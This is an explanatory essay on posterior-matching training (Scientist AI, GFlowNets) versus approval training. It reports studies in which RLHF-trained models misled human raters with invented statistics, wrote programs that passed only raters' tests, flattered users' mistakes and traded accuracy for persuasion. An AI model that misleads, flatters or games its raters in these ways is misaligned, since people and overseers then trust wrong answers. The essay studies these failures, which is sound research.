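# Does training an AI to match a Bayesian posterior remove the incentive to produce persuasive rather than probable theories?

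## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Posterior matching is a proposed way of training AI systems that produce scientific theories. The system learns to output each theory in proportion to its Bayesian posterior probability, which is the probability of the theory given the data, instead of learning from people's reactions to its answers. The main advocates are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and LawZero, the nonprofit where he now pursues the idea. They argue that this training gives the system no incentive to be convincing. Whether they are right depends on the training objective, where the prior and the data come from, how closely a real network matches the posterior, and what people do with the results.

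Suppose a group of oncologists gives an AI system twenty years of trial records and asks why a certain drug stops working in some patients. The system returns a two-page theory based on a mechanism that nobody in the group had considered. The theory is clear and connects several separate findings, and everyone who reads it is impressed. Testing it will take three years, so the oncologists first want to know why the system produced this theory rather than another. The records may support it best, or readers may have given high marks during training to outputs that were clear, unifying and a little surprising. The text could be identical in both cases. The oncologists can't settle the question by how impressed they are, because training on readers' marks would produce theories that impress readers.

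### Prior, likelihood, posterior and approval

A wet lawn illustrates the Bayesian terms. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example, but the numbers here are invented. Suppose that in 100 nights it rains on 20, a timer sets off the sprinkler on 5 others, and nothing else wets the grass. Before anyone looks outside, rain has a probability of 20% and the sprinkler 5%. These are the priors. The likelihood is the probability of an observation if a given explanation is true. Either cause is certain to soak the lawn, so for wet grass both likelihoods are 1. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, then rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives rain a posterior of 80%, because rain accounts for 20 of the 25 wet mornings.

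Now someone notices that the garden path is dry. The sprinkler never reaches the path, and after a rainy night the path has dried by morning only one time in 20. So the path is dry on all 5 sprinkler mornings and on one of the 20 rainy mornings. The posterior for the sprinkler rises to five in six, about 83%.

Weather records can supply the prior in the lawn example, but a new theory of drug resistance has no such records, so its prior has to come from somewhere else. The usual proposal is to favor shorter theories. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio suggested a prior proportional to 2<sup>−L</sup>, where L is the theory's description length (the number of bits it takes to write the theory down in some chosen language). Each extra bit halves the prior, so ten superfluous bits make it 1,024 times smaller, and only a better fit with the data can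 make up the difference. The prior depends heavily on the choice of language, which Bengio and colleagues left open in 2025.

Approval training instead uses ratings of the system's outputs, given by people or by a model trained to predict people's judgments, and makes highly rated outputs more frequent. The main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common step in building chat assistants. For example, an assistant might explain the wet lawn every morning and learn from the household's thumbs up or down. The family has forgotten about the timer and finds the sprinkler story hard to believe, so they give "rain" a thumbs up even on mornings with a dry path, when rain is the cause only one time in six. An assistant that learns well from this feedback will learn to answer "rain". An assistant that matched the posterior would answer "sprinkler" on five such mornings in six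 and "rain" on the sixth, or would report the two probabilities, whatever the family thought of them.

### The argument

The plainest version appears in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*. Developers train assistants to please, the essay argues, whereas LawZero's own model "never has any incentive to produce outputs based on what humans want to hear". A fuller and more technical statement comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Assembled from the two, the argument has four premises:

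1. Approval training rewards an output for its effect on whoever rates it. Where a convincing theory can earn a better rating than its probability justifies, training pushes toward convincing theories.
2. The prior and the data alone determine a theory's posterior probability. How an audience would react to the theory appears in neither.
3. The posterior-matching objective has a single optimum, the posterior itself. Any departure from it, including a shift toward a more convincing theory, makes the training score worse.
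4. Developers add no other signal that rewards, ranks or selects the model for what happens once people have its answers (LawZero's term is consequence-invariant training).

The conclusion is that training does not reward the model for how convincing a theory is, and that a model that reaches the optimum produces theories in proportion to their posterior probability.

The premise that the training objective has a single optimum matters because many objectives allow several equally good answers. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that when several explanations fit the data equally well, a learner under ordinary objectives does just as well by putting all its belief in one of them. The objective doesn't determine which one, so the learner could favor an explanation because it is persuasive. Training the model to match the posterior removes this freedom. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and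 colleagues require a loss that equals zero when the model's probabilities are exactly those of the posterior and is positive everywhere else. (Generative flow networks, which learn to build objects with probability proportional to a given score, are one way to pursue such an optimum.) The 2025 paper argues that this helps safety because a single correct output leaves no alternative that someone or something could choose for its influence on the reader. The exception is a question with contradictory assumptions. Its conditions have probability zero, so the posterior is undefined and any answer satisfies the objective.

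The argument so far is mathematical and concerns the optimum. But the premise that the audience appears in neither the prior nor the data is an empirical claim about how people assemble both. It seems the most doubtful of the four premises, because people wrote most of the data.

The argument took about three years to reach this form. In May 2023 Bengio, in *AI Scientists*, described a neural network that generates theories one at a time, with frequencies close to their posterior probabilities. He argued that it would be safe because it has no goals and never acts in the world. The argument was not yet about persuasion. The concern in the 2024 post was confidently wrong predictions of harm, and the post contrasted a system that explains data with a language model that mimics the text it has read. By February 2025 the contrast with seeking approval was explicit. Bengio and colleagues presented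 a "Scientist AI" meant to explain the world from observations, as opposed to acting in it "to imitate or please humans". It had a world model to generate theories and an inference machine to answer questions by averaging over them.

LawZero then rearranged the parts, first in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from March by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), and then in the formal paper of July. In the formal paper, a network named the Predictor assigns probabilities to statements and has the posterior as its target, while another network, the Explainer, proposes which explanations the Predictor should consider. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the proposing network may sometimes generate misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that a neutral estimator then evaluates them.

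This is a real change for the oncologists. The 2023 promise was that the system would generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability. The 2026 promise is mainly about the probability the system assigns to a theory that has already been proposed.

The evidence for either promise is mostly theoretical. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried the relevant inference methods only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than frontier models. The 2026 paper gives requirements for turning raw text into suitable training data but no finished algorithm, and its accuracy claims hold in the limit of ample data and computation.

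### Convincing, lovely and likely

The philosopher Peter Lipton drew a distinction that helps to state the worry. His *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991, second edition 2004) separates the likeliest explanation, which the evidence best supports, from the loveliest, which would give the most understanding if it were true. The likeliest explanation is not always the loveliest. It is very likely that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", but this explains next to nothing. A conspiracy theory can be lovely because it traces many unrelated events to one hidden cause, and still be very improbable.

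Lipton thought that loveliness is a guide to likeliness, and that people often work out which explanation is more probable by asking which would explain more. He also took seriously the objections that nobody has shown the actual world to be the loveliest of the possible ones, and that loveliness may depend on who is judging.

Being convincing is a separate, psychological property: how strongly a theory persuades a particular audience. Loveliness is only one source of it. Others include a confident tone, a familiar idea, a respected name and fluent prose. The oncologists' theory impressed them partly because it unified loose findings, and if Lipton was right, their reaction is some evidence that the theory is true. Posterior matching is not meant to remove this kind of appeal. A prior that favours short descriptions also favours theories that explain many facts with few assumptions, so even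 a system that matched its posterior perfectly would often produce theories that experts find attractive.

The test therefore has to compare theories that are equally probable on the evidence, rather than ask only whether a system's theories are convincing. There is pressure toward persuasiveness if the system outputs the more convincing of two such theories more often, or if people keep it more often. Fornasiere and colleagues describe nearly this situation when they imagine two competing theories that are equally consistent with all past observations. They write that the Scientist AI would average across both. Given equal priors, it would give each theory the same weight, even if one were much better written. A system that learned from readers' ratings would tend to favour the better-written one.

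Whether two theories are "equally probable" depends on the prior. If a system's prior favors convincing theories, its posterior will assign the convincing theory a higher probability, and a comparison using that posterior won't reveal this bias. The test only works with a prior that doesn't favor theories for their audience appeal. No unique prior of this kind exists, because description length depends on the language used to measure it. But one can still ask whether any particular advantage comes from the theory's content and fit or from people liking it.

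Wording raises a related difficulty. Bengio and colleagues wanted their system to compute the probability that a claim is true separately from the probability of choosing certain words to express it. That is sensible, but the same theory can be written in a dull version or a gripping one with the same posterior, so a system that presents its theories in prose needs some other basis for choosing the wording.

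A system can also fail the test without any incentive to persuade. Suppose a network overrates a neat theory because it lacked the computing power to work out that the theory fits some patients badly. Its output is convincing and wrong, but training never rewarded it for convincing anyone, and further training should shrink the error. With an incentive to persuade, a more capable model may instead produce errors that are harder to spot. Bengio and colleagues' definition of honesty in the 2026 paper reflects this difference. An honest Predictor is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", but it can still be mistaken because of a bad prior, too little data or too little computation.

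The oncologists lose three years whether or not the error came from an incentive to persuade. The incentive still matters to them, because an error that survived training by convincing people is more likely than other errors to be one that experts overlook.

### Three ways the argument could fail

**A posterior can inherit bias from its prior and data.** If striking theories get more papers, citations and retellings than dull ones of equal merit, a collection of human writing can make them look better supported than they are. A network that matches the resulting posterior perfectly will reproduce that bias. Calibration alone doesn't prevent this. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a model can give well-calibrated predictions of what people would write and still pass on their deceptions and biases. LawZero's main remedy is to record ordinary human claims as communication acts, meaning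 facts about who said what. The formal paper's proofs do not cover deliberately engineered priors and datasets.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over all theories, so a network has to approximate it. In 2024, Bengio distinguished three kinds of error. The network can overlook good theories, admit bad ones, or have the right theories with slightly wrong probabilities. He worried most about overlooked theories, because a network that gives a theory almost no probability will almost never generate it, so its own samples will not reveal the omission. Such omissions do not necessarily favour persuasive theories, but they would, even with no reward for persuasion, if the network found familiar, well-told theories more easily than equally probable obscure ones.

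**People or software filter the outputs afterwards.** Suppose the oncologists' system flawlessly draws 200 theories in exact proportion to their posterior. A researcher skims them and forwards the three that grip her. Her colleagues now see theories selected by human approval, even though the model was not. The formal paper requires the software around the Predictor to select outputs only by explicit, audited criteria, which is harder to demand of a tired reader with a long list. Her choices may also affect later models. If the three theories become papers, and those papers enter the next model's training data, that model will learn from evidence shaped partly by her taste.

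## How training on human approval favours convincing errors

The case for posterior matching mostly concerns systems that don't yet exist, but its claim that approval training favours convincing theories concerns existing systems, which researchers have measured.

### From a rater's choice to a reward

Approval training usually begins with pairs. Developers give a language model a prompt, take two of its answers and ask a person which is better. From many thousands of such choices they fit a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a number, its reward. The standard link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

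P(a rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(y) − r(y′))</sup>)

Here r(y) is the reward of answer y. If two answers have equal rewards, the model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If the rewards differ by 1, it predicts that 73% of raters will choose the answer with the higher reward, and if they differ by 2.2, it predicts 90%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula has no term for whether either answer is true.

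Next, developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn more reward, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized version of this step. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to

(its probability under the original model) × e<sup>βr(y)</sup>

where β sets how hard training pushes. The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with the reward standing where the evidence would be. A cheaper method leaves the language model unchanged, draws N answers from it and releases the one with the highest reward.

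Suppose that, for the household with the wet lawn, the original assistant matches the posterior on mornings with a dry path, answering "sprinkler" five times in six. The family, choosing between the two answers, picks "rain" nine times in ten. The reward model can reproduce their choices only by giving "rain" a reward about 2.2 higher. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of "rain" by nine, raising its share of the assistant's answers from 17% to 64%. With β = 2, the share reaches 94%. The error comes from the family's choices, since the reward model fits them perfectly and the optimizer finds the true optimum. More ratings from the same family would only make the estimate of the wrong reward more precise.

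Only a systematic mistake has this effect. If the family chose by tossing a coin, the two rewards would be equal and the assistant would not change. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that a kind of answer becomes more common exactly when, among the original model's answers, it is positively correlated with e<sup>βr</sup>. The shift is small if the original model almost always gives the same kind of answer, because there is little for training to reweight. When training pressure is light, the direction of the shift depends on the average log-odds of the raters' choices, so a few nearly unanimous comparisons can outweigh many narrowly decided ones.

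### Higher approval without better answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early controlled demonstration with human raters, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem, 34 on average. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters.

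The team trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers from the public site Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they imitated what their raters did. Raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, and the team therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

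Thirty-five readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers, with three minutes for each question and the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after approval training.

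Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed what the raters thought:

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
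| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

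Training changed the kind of errors the model made. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or quoted something irrelevant. Afterwards, it kept to one line of argument and invented statistics that raters found authoritative. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but it was laid out so clearly that raters could easily find the mistake.

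Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. This kind of probe had detected a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but here it did little better than guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the probe failed to carry over from one task to another. The network may still contain some signal that a different probe could find.

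### Rewarding correctness instead

The most useful part of the study for posterior matching is a control experiment in its appendix. Wen and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning but rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing all the tests. People then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness went up, while approval rose only a little or fell. People's tendency to accept wrong answers grew much less than under approval training.

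In the reading task, the reward ignored the quality of the argument, so the arguments stayed generally unconvincing and raters often answered that they were unsure. In the programming task, raters became more confident and better calibrated, perhaps because a program, unlike a choice between two options, is itself evidence of whether it is correct.

This separates approval from accuracy, which usually go together. With the same learning method, rewarding approval increased approval but hardly improved accuracy, while rewarding accuracy did the reverse. The misleading answers therefore came from what the developers rewarded, and reinforcement learning itself did not require them. If the oncologists compared two systems by how good their theories sounded, they could easily prefer the one that was right less often.

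However, the control needed known correct answers, which a new theory of drug resistance doesn't have. This experiment doesn't test whether a prior and existing data can replace those answers.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that bugs probably inflated the effect. In the reading task, the code cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length before the model received them. The critics used GPT-4o to check the examples, and it classified 86–88% as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received no passage. When the critics reran the original set-up, the model came to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time while its reward kept rising.

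The critics then repaired the version that used general chatbot preferences. They gave both networks the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and let it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended partly on the choice of model.

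The critique repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would have accepted the repaired model's remaining errors. On the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem statements, and that a limit on output length may have encouraged the dense programs that raters struggled to read. They would still be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming effect. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and dispute only how far this experiment shows it happening in ordinary training.

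Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said many developers have to cut long texts. The team also said it had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because a person with limited time can't check a long source against every answer.

The critics have the stronger argument about chat assistants. A competent developer would not train a reading assistant on passages it can't read, and the 24-point rise in accepted errors is a poor estimate of what ordinary approval training does. But the faulty set-up looks less artificial for new scientific theories. A panel rating the oncologists' theory also lacks the evidence it needs, because the trial that would settle the matter hasn't taken place. When neither the raters nor the model can work out which answer is right, the model can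 earn more reward mainly by making its answers sound better.

### Training for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied a more direct form of the pressure on a much larger scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. They then checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the models had made.

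In one part of the study, the team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most, regardless of accuracy. With open-source Llama models, this selection raised the average change in opinion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale, from a baseline of 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

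By contrast, training the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points and did not measurably change persuasiveness. Persuasive examples in the training data therefore don't lower accuracy by themselves. Accuracy fell when the system chose each reply for its predicted effect on the listener.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared two releases of GPT-4o, which they assumed were the same size and differed only in how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage. The March 2025 release was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The details of that training aren't public, so the comparison can't show that rewarding approval caused either change.

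The models were most persuasive in the conditions where they made the largest number of checkable claims, and the models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive combination of methods, the researchers estimated that 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the inaccuracy itself does not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points but its persuasiveness did not increase. Selection more likely favoured a high density of apparent evidence, which a model can supply more easily than accurate evidence.

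These experiments measured changes in political opinion rather than ratings of theories, and the models were told to persuade. The effect of selection was also modest, particularly for commercial models, where it added 0.63 points of persuasion on average. But the direction of the effect is relevant to science. A theory with two dozen specific supporting facts would impress most reviewers, and few would check them all.

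### Agreeing with the user

Most chat assistants are not instructed to persuade anyone. Training on ratings alone produces something closer to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user seems to believe even when it is false. Bengio and colleagues cite sycophancy as a present-day example of misalignment.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions with known answers and added pressure from the user, either a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer or a challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average.

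The team then used a reward model to pick the best of N new answers. Picking from a larger batch made sycophantic answers more frequent on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less frequent on other prompts. After full approval training, a model was more sycophantic overall than it had been before.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this. Shared misconceptions are the more worrying possibility for science, because specialists in a field have usually read the same papers and made the same assumptions. Adding more raters from the field would not average out an error they all share.

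### When approval does track truth

People usually prefer true answers to false ones, and the same evidence can be read as support for approval training. On 60–70% of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, the reward did not favour the user's mistake, even under pressure. In the repaired reading experiment, a general reward model helped to raise accuracy by 23 points. Even the answer key for that experiment came from three to five people judging each question, who differed from the misled raters largely in having no time limit and a few more opinions to draw on.

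Approval is a good guide to whether an answer is correct when raters can check it, know enough to judge it and have time to do so. A programmer who can run a complete set of tests will rarely approve a broken program, and a mathematician with a week to spare will find most gaps in a short proof. When raters don't check, they can approve a wrong answer without noticing the error. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* gives the example of references. Raters must look up the sources to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, but this takes a lot of work, and the usual process for collecting preferences doesn't include it.

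New theories often fall outside these conditions. The oncologists can't check the central claim for three years, however carefully they read. They are experts, but partly in the theories that the new one would replace. More time would help them check some parts, such as the arithmetic, the cited trials and the fit with twenty years of records, and their approval of those parts would probably track the truth well. But several theories might pass these checks, and the ratings would then depend on which one the panel found most appealing. No study has yet tested approval training on expert judgments of new theories, so the size of the resulting bias is unknown.

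Hard optimization can also favour wrong answers even when right ones earn more approval on average. Shapira and colleagues show that, as β grows, a few wrong answers with exceptionally high rewards can turn training from reducing errors to increasing them. Suppose half of a model's theories are right and each earns a reward of 1. The other half are wrong, and 99% of those earn 0, while the remaining 1% are so convincing that they earn 5. The average reward is then 1 for right theories and about 0.05 for wrong ones. Training with β = 1 reduces the share of wrong theories from 50% to 48%, but training with β = 2 raises it to 97%, and nearly all of these are the convincing ones.

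Developers can correct a bias they can detect. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents training from making a model more sycophantic. Using this penalty requires a detector for answers that agree with the user. An equivalent penalty for theories would need a detector for theories that convince people more than their probability warrants. To build that detector, developers would need to estimate the probability without relying on people's approval.

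## How a sampler is trained to match a posterior, and where the protection comes from

Posterior matching uses the prior times the likelihood as its training target, so it doesn't need people's approval. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed doing this with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to build objects step by step so that each finished object appears with probability proportional to a score. Readers' reactions stay out of training as long as the score excludes them, but the same mathematics works equally well for any positive score, including readers' approval.

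### Two rival theories

Suppose the oncologists have only two candidate theories. Theory A attributes drug resistance to a single gene. Theory B attributes it to poor absorption of the drug and fast clearance by the liver, which must occur together. A is the better story, and readers approve of it far more often. Both theories are short when written in a compact language for describing such mechanisms, and each additional bit of description halves a theory's prior probability.

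| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 10 bits | 12 bits |
| Prior weight | 1/1,024 | 1/4,096 |
| Likelihood (probability of the trial records) | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Posterior | one third | two thirds |
| Readers' approval | 0.9 | 0.3 |

B's two extra bits make its prior a quarter of A's, but the trial records are eight times as probable under B as under A. B is therefore twice as probable as A. Real records would be far less probable under either theory, but only the ratio of the two probabilities affects the result.

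A theory's score, R, is its prior weight times its likelihood, which comes to about 0.0000195 for A and 0.0000391 for B. Dividing each score by Z, the sum of all the scores, gives the posterior. With two theories this takes a few seconds. But there are already more than a million different strings of 20 bits, and a realistic theory might need thousands of bits, so nobody can add up all the scores to find Z. Scoring one theory at a time can still be easy, at least when the theory is a program that assigns a probability to the records. (For a theory in prose, a person or a model has to judge how probable the records would be, and that judgment could let taste back in.)

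The traditional way to sample without the missing sum is Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from one candidate and proposes a long series of small random changes, accepting or rejecting each so that the chain eventually visits every candidate in proportion to its score. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a chain can take exponentially long to cross from one good region to another when the region between them scores badly. Rival theories are often separated in this way, because a mixture of half of one and half of the other may explain nothing. A GFlowNet instead builds every sample from scratch. It does the computationally heavy search once, during training, and each sample afterwards takes little computation. This is called "amortized inference".

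### Building a theory step by step

If a sampler matches the posterior, its probability of producing any theory x, multiplied by Z, equals R(x). Jain and colleagues derive a training loss from this equation. A network estimates both the probability and Z, and the loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. The network never has to compute Z by adding up all the scores, because it can learn Z during training.

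A theory is too large to choose in a single step, so the network assembles it from pieces:

- A **state** is a partly built object. The initial state is empty.
- An **action** adds a piece, such as a clause of a theory or an arrow in a diagram. A final action declares the object finished. No action removes a piece, so construction never returns to an earlier state.
- A **trajectory** is a complete route from the empty state to a finished object.
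- The **forward policy**, P<sub>F</sub>, gives the probability of each possible next step.
- The **backward policy**, P<sub>B</sub>, gives the probability of each possible previous step, starting from a given state and working back.

The method includes a backward policy because different routes can lead to the same object. Theory B has two clauses, one about absorption and one about clearance, and the network can write them in either order. The number of routes grows quickly with the object's size. A diagram with ten arrows has about 3.6 million routes, one for each order in which the network could draw the arrows.

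Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed a loss that compares the two sides over a whole route. For a trajectory τ that ends in the object x, it is

L(τ) = [ log ( Z × P<sub>F</sub>(τ) / ( R(x) × P<sub>B</sub>(τ) ) ) ]²

Here P<sub>F</sub>(τ) and P<sub>B</sub>(τ) are the products of the forward and backward probabilities along the route. In training, the network generates a route, usually with extra randomness so that it explores. The software then computes the loss and adjusts the network and its estimate of Z to reduce that loss. Earlier losses compared only neighbouring states. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) explains that they needed many updates before an error in the score of a finished object affected the first steps that led to it.

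The loss on a route is zero exactly when

Z × P<sub>F</sub>(τ) = R(x) × P<sub>B</sub>(τ)

Suppose this holds for every route. Take one finished object x and add up the equation over all the routes that lead to it. On the left, the forward probabilities of these routes add up to P(x), the total probability that the network produces x. This makes the left side Z × P(x). On the right, the backward probabilities add up to 1, because anyone who starts from x and takes the object apart piece by piece must reach the empty state by one of these routes. That leaves R(x). So Z × P(x) = R(x), or

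P(x) = R(x) / Z

The probabilities of all finished objects add up to 1, so Z equals the sum of all the scores. If R is the prior times the likelihood, R(x)/Z is the posterior.

In units of A's score, the two-theory example has R(A) = 1, R(B) = 2 and Z = 3. One route leads to A, and zero loss requires 3 times its probability to equal 1, so the network takes it one third of the time. Two routes lead to B. If the backward policy splits evenly between them, zero loss requires 3 times the probability of each to equal 2 × ½, so each has probability one third and B's total probability is two thirds.

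Without the backward policy, a learner might take each route in proportion to the score at its end. Each of the two routes to B would then have a weight of 2, and the single route to A a weight of 1, so B would appear 80% of the time. The extra 13 points would come from B having two clauses that can go in either order, which is not evidence for anything. This problem doesn't arise when a model writes text strictly from left to right, because each unfinished text then has only one possible predecessor. The backward probability is therefore always 1, and the loss reduces to the simpler version.

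### What the theorem guarantees

This loss does not depend on readers' approval. If approval of A fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the losses and the updates to the network would stay the same, and the optimal sampler would still produce A one third of the time. An optimal sampler therefore adds no pressure toward persuasiveness beyond what is already in the prior and the likelihood.

The loss also penalizes a drift toward the convincing theory. Suppose the network started producing A 75% of the time and split the rest evenly between the two routes to B. With Z at its correct value of 3, the loss would be about 0.66 on the route to A and 0.96 on each route to B. Adjusting Z couldn't remove the penalty, because no single value makes all three losses zero unless the three routes are equally likely.

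The theorem of Whitammer and colleagues requires a positive score, a network flexible enough to represent the right probabilities, and zero loss on all routes, including those the network seldom takes. A network that always produced A and had learned Z = 1 instead of 3 would have zero loss on everything it produced, since 1 × 1 = 1 × 1, and the mistake would show only if it tried B. Bengio says in a talk abstract, *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, that training needs an exploratory policy to discover high-scoring regions, and Jain and colleagues describe how to choose a good one as an open question.

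The guarantee covers how often each finished theory appears, but not the order in which the network writes its parts. The network can divide B's two thirds between its two routes in many ways and still have zero loss, as long as the backward policy divides them the same way. If developers fix the backward policy, only one forward policy is optimal, as *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) notes. Either way, A appears one third of the time.

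The argument can also hold when the dataset is too large to process in full for every theory the network tries, as twenty years of trial records may be. Jain and colleagues suggest estimating the log-likelihood from a random batch of records, scaled up to the size of the full set. The estimate is noisy, so the loss no longer reaches zero. But if the estimate is right on average, the noise adds the same amount to the loss whatever the network does, so the best sampler is still the one that matches the full posterior.

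The theorem takes the score R as given. It shows that a perfectly trained sampler has no incentive to depart from R, but does not address whether R is a good score to match.

### The same loss with a different score

Suppose a developer uses readers' approval as the score. Then R(A) = 0.9, R(B) = 0.3 and Z = 1.2, and the optimal sampler produces A 75% of the time. The derivation still holds, so the optimal output frequencies are still unique and the loss still penalizes any departure from them. But a shift toward the more probable theory now counts as an error, and training pushes the network back toward the more convincing one.

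GFlowNet projects have used many scores that are not posteriors. In the molecule design work that Jain and colleagues review, the score came from a neural network trained on docking simulations of 300,000 molecules to estimate how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. The simulations are only a rough guide to binding, and binding is only part of what makes a good drug. The GFlowNet learned to sample from the network's estimates, so even an exact match would have reproduced their errors.

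*Proof Flow* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applied GFlowNet training to a 350-million-parameter language model that writes steps of mathematical proofs. The proof checker Lean can confirm a finished proof with certainty, but most attempts ended without one. The team therefore also trained on a score for incomplete proofs, using another model that rated how promising each step looked. They wrote that their method was "gated by the quality of our reward model". In their tests with limited compute, ordinary training on known proofs matched or beat it.

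The same choice of target arises for LawZero's Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements. Bengio and colleagues describe the posterior probability of a hidden fact as a deterministic function of the data, so a perfect Predictor could give only one answer. It would assign a probability of one third to theory A being true. A network trained with an equally strict objective to predict whether the next reader would approve of A would answer 0.9. Both answers would be perfectly calibrated for their different targets, and neither network would have any incentive to exaggerate.

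### Approval training as Bayesian inference

The usual form of approval training is closer to posterior matching than the contrast between them suggests. Its objective is the reward minus the penalty for drifting from the original model, here called the reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the optimum of this objective gives each output x a probability proportional to

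reference(x) × e<sup>r(x)/β</sup>

where r(x) is the reward. This is the formula that Shapira and colleagues analysed, except that β now measures the strength of the penalty and divides the reward. A small β means strong pressure from the reward.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out in a few lines. Call the distribution in the formula the target, and let Z be the sum that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the definition of the divergence and collecting terms gives

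expected reward − β × KL(model, reference) = β × log Z − β × KL(model, target)

Training can't change Z, because Z depends only on the reference model and the rewards. It can therefore raise the right-hand side only by bringing the model closer to the target, and the right-hand side is highest when the two are identical.

Korbak and colleagues take the target's resemblance to Bayes' rule literally. They treat the reference model as the prior, which training updates on the evidence that the model's output is good according to the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets the result in the same way, with the reward specifying the log-likelihood. A model trained perfectly in this way therefore matches a posterior, but that posterior doesn't give the probability that each theory is true given the trial records.

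Suppose the reference model is already perfect and produces A one third of the time and B two thirds. Developers then give it a round of approval training with β = 0.3. The reward multiplies A's weight by e<sup>3</sup>, about 20.1, and B's by e<sup>1</sup>, about 2.7. This has the same effect as 7.4 to 1 evidence for A, which nearly cancels the 8 to 1 evidence for B in twenty years of trial records. The model ends up producing A about 79% of the time, close to the 80% that the prior alone would give.

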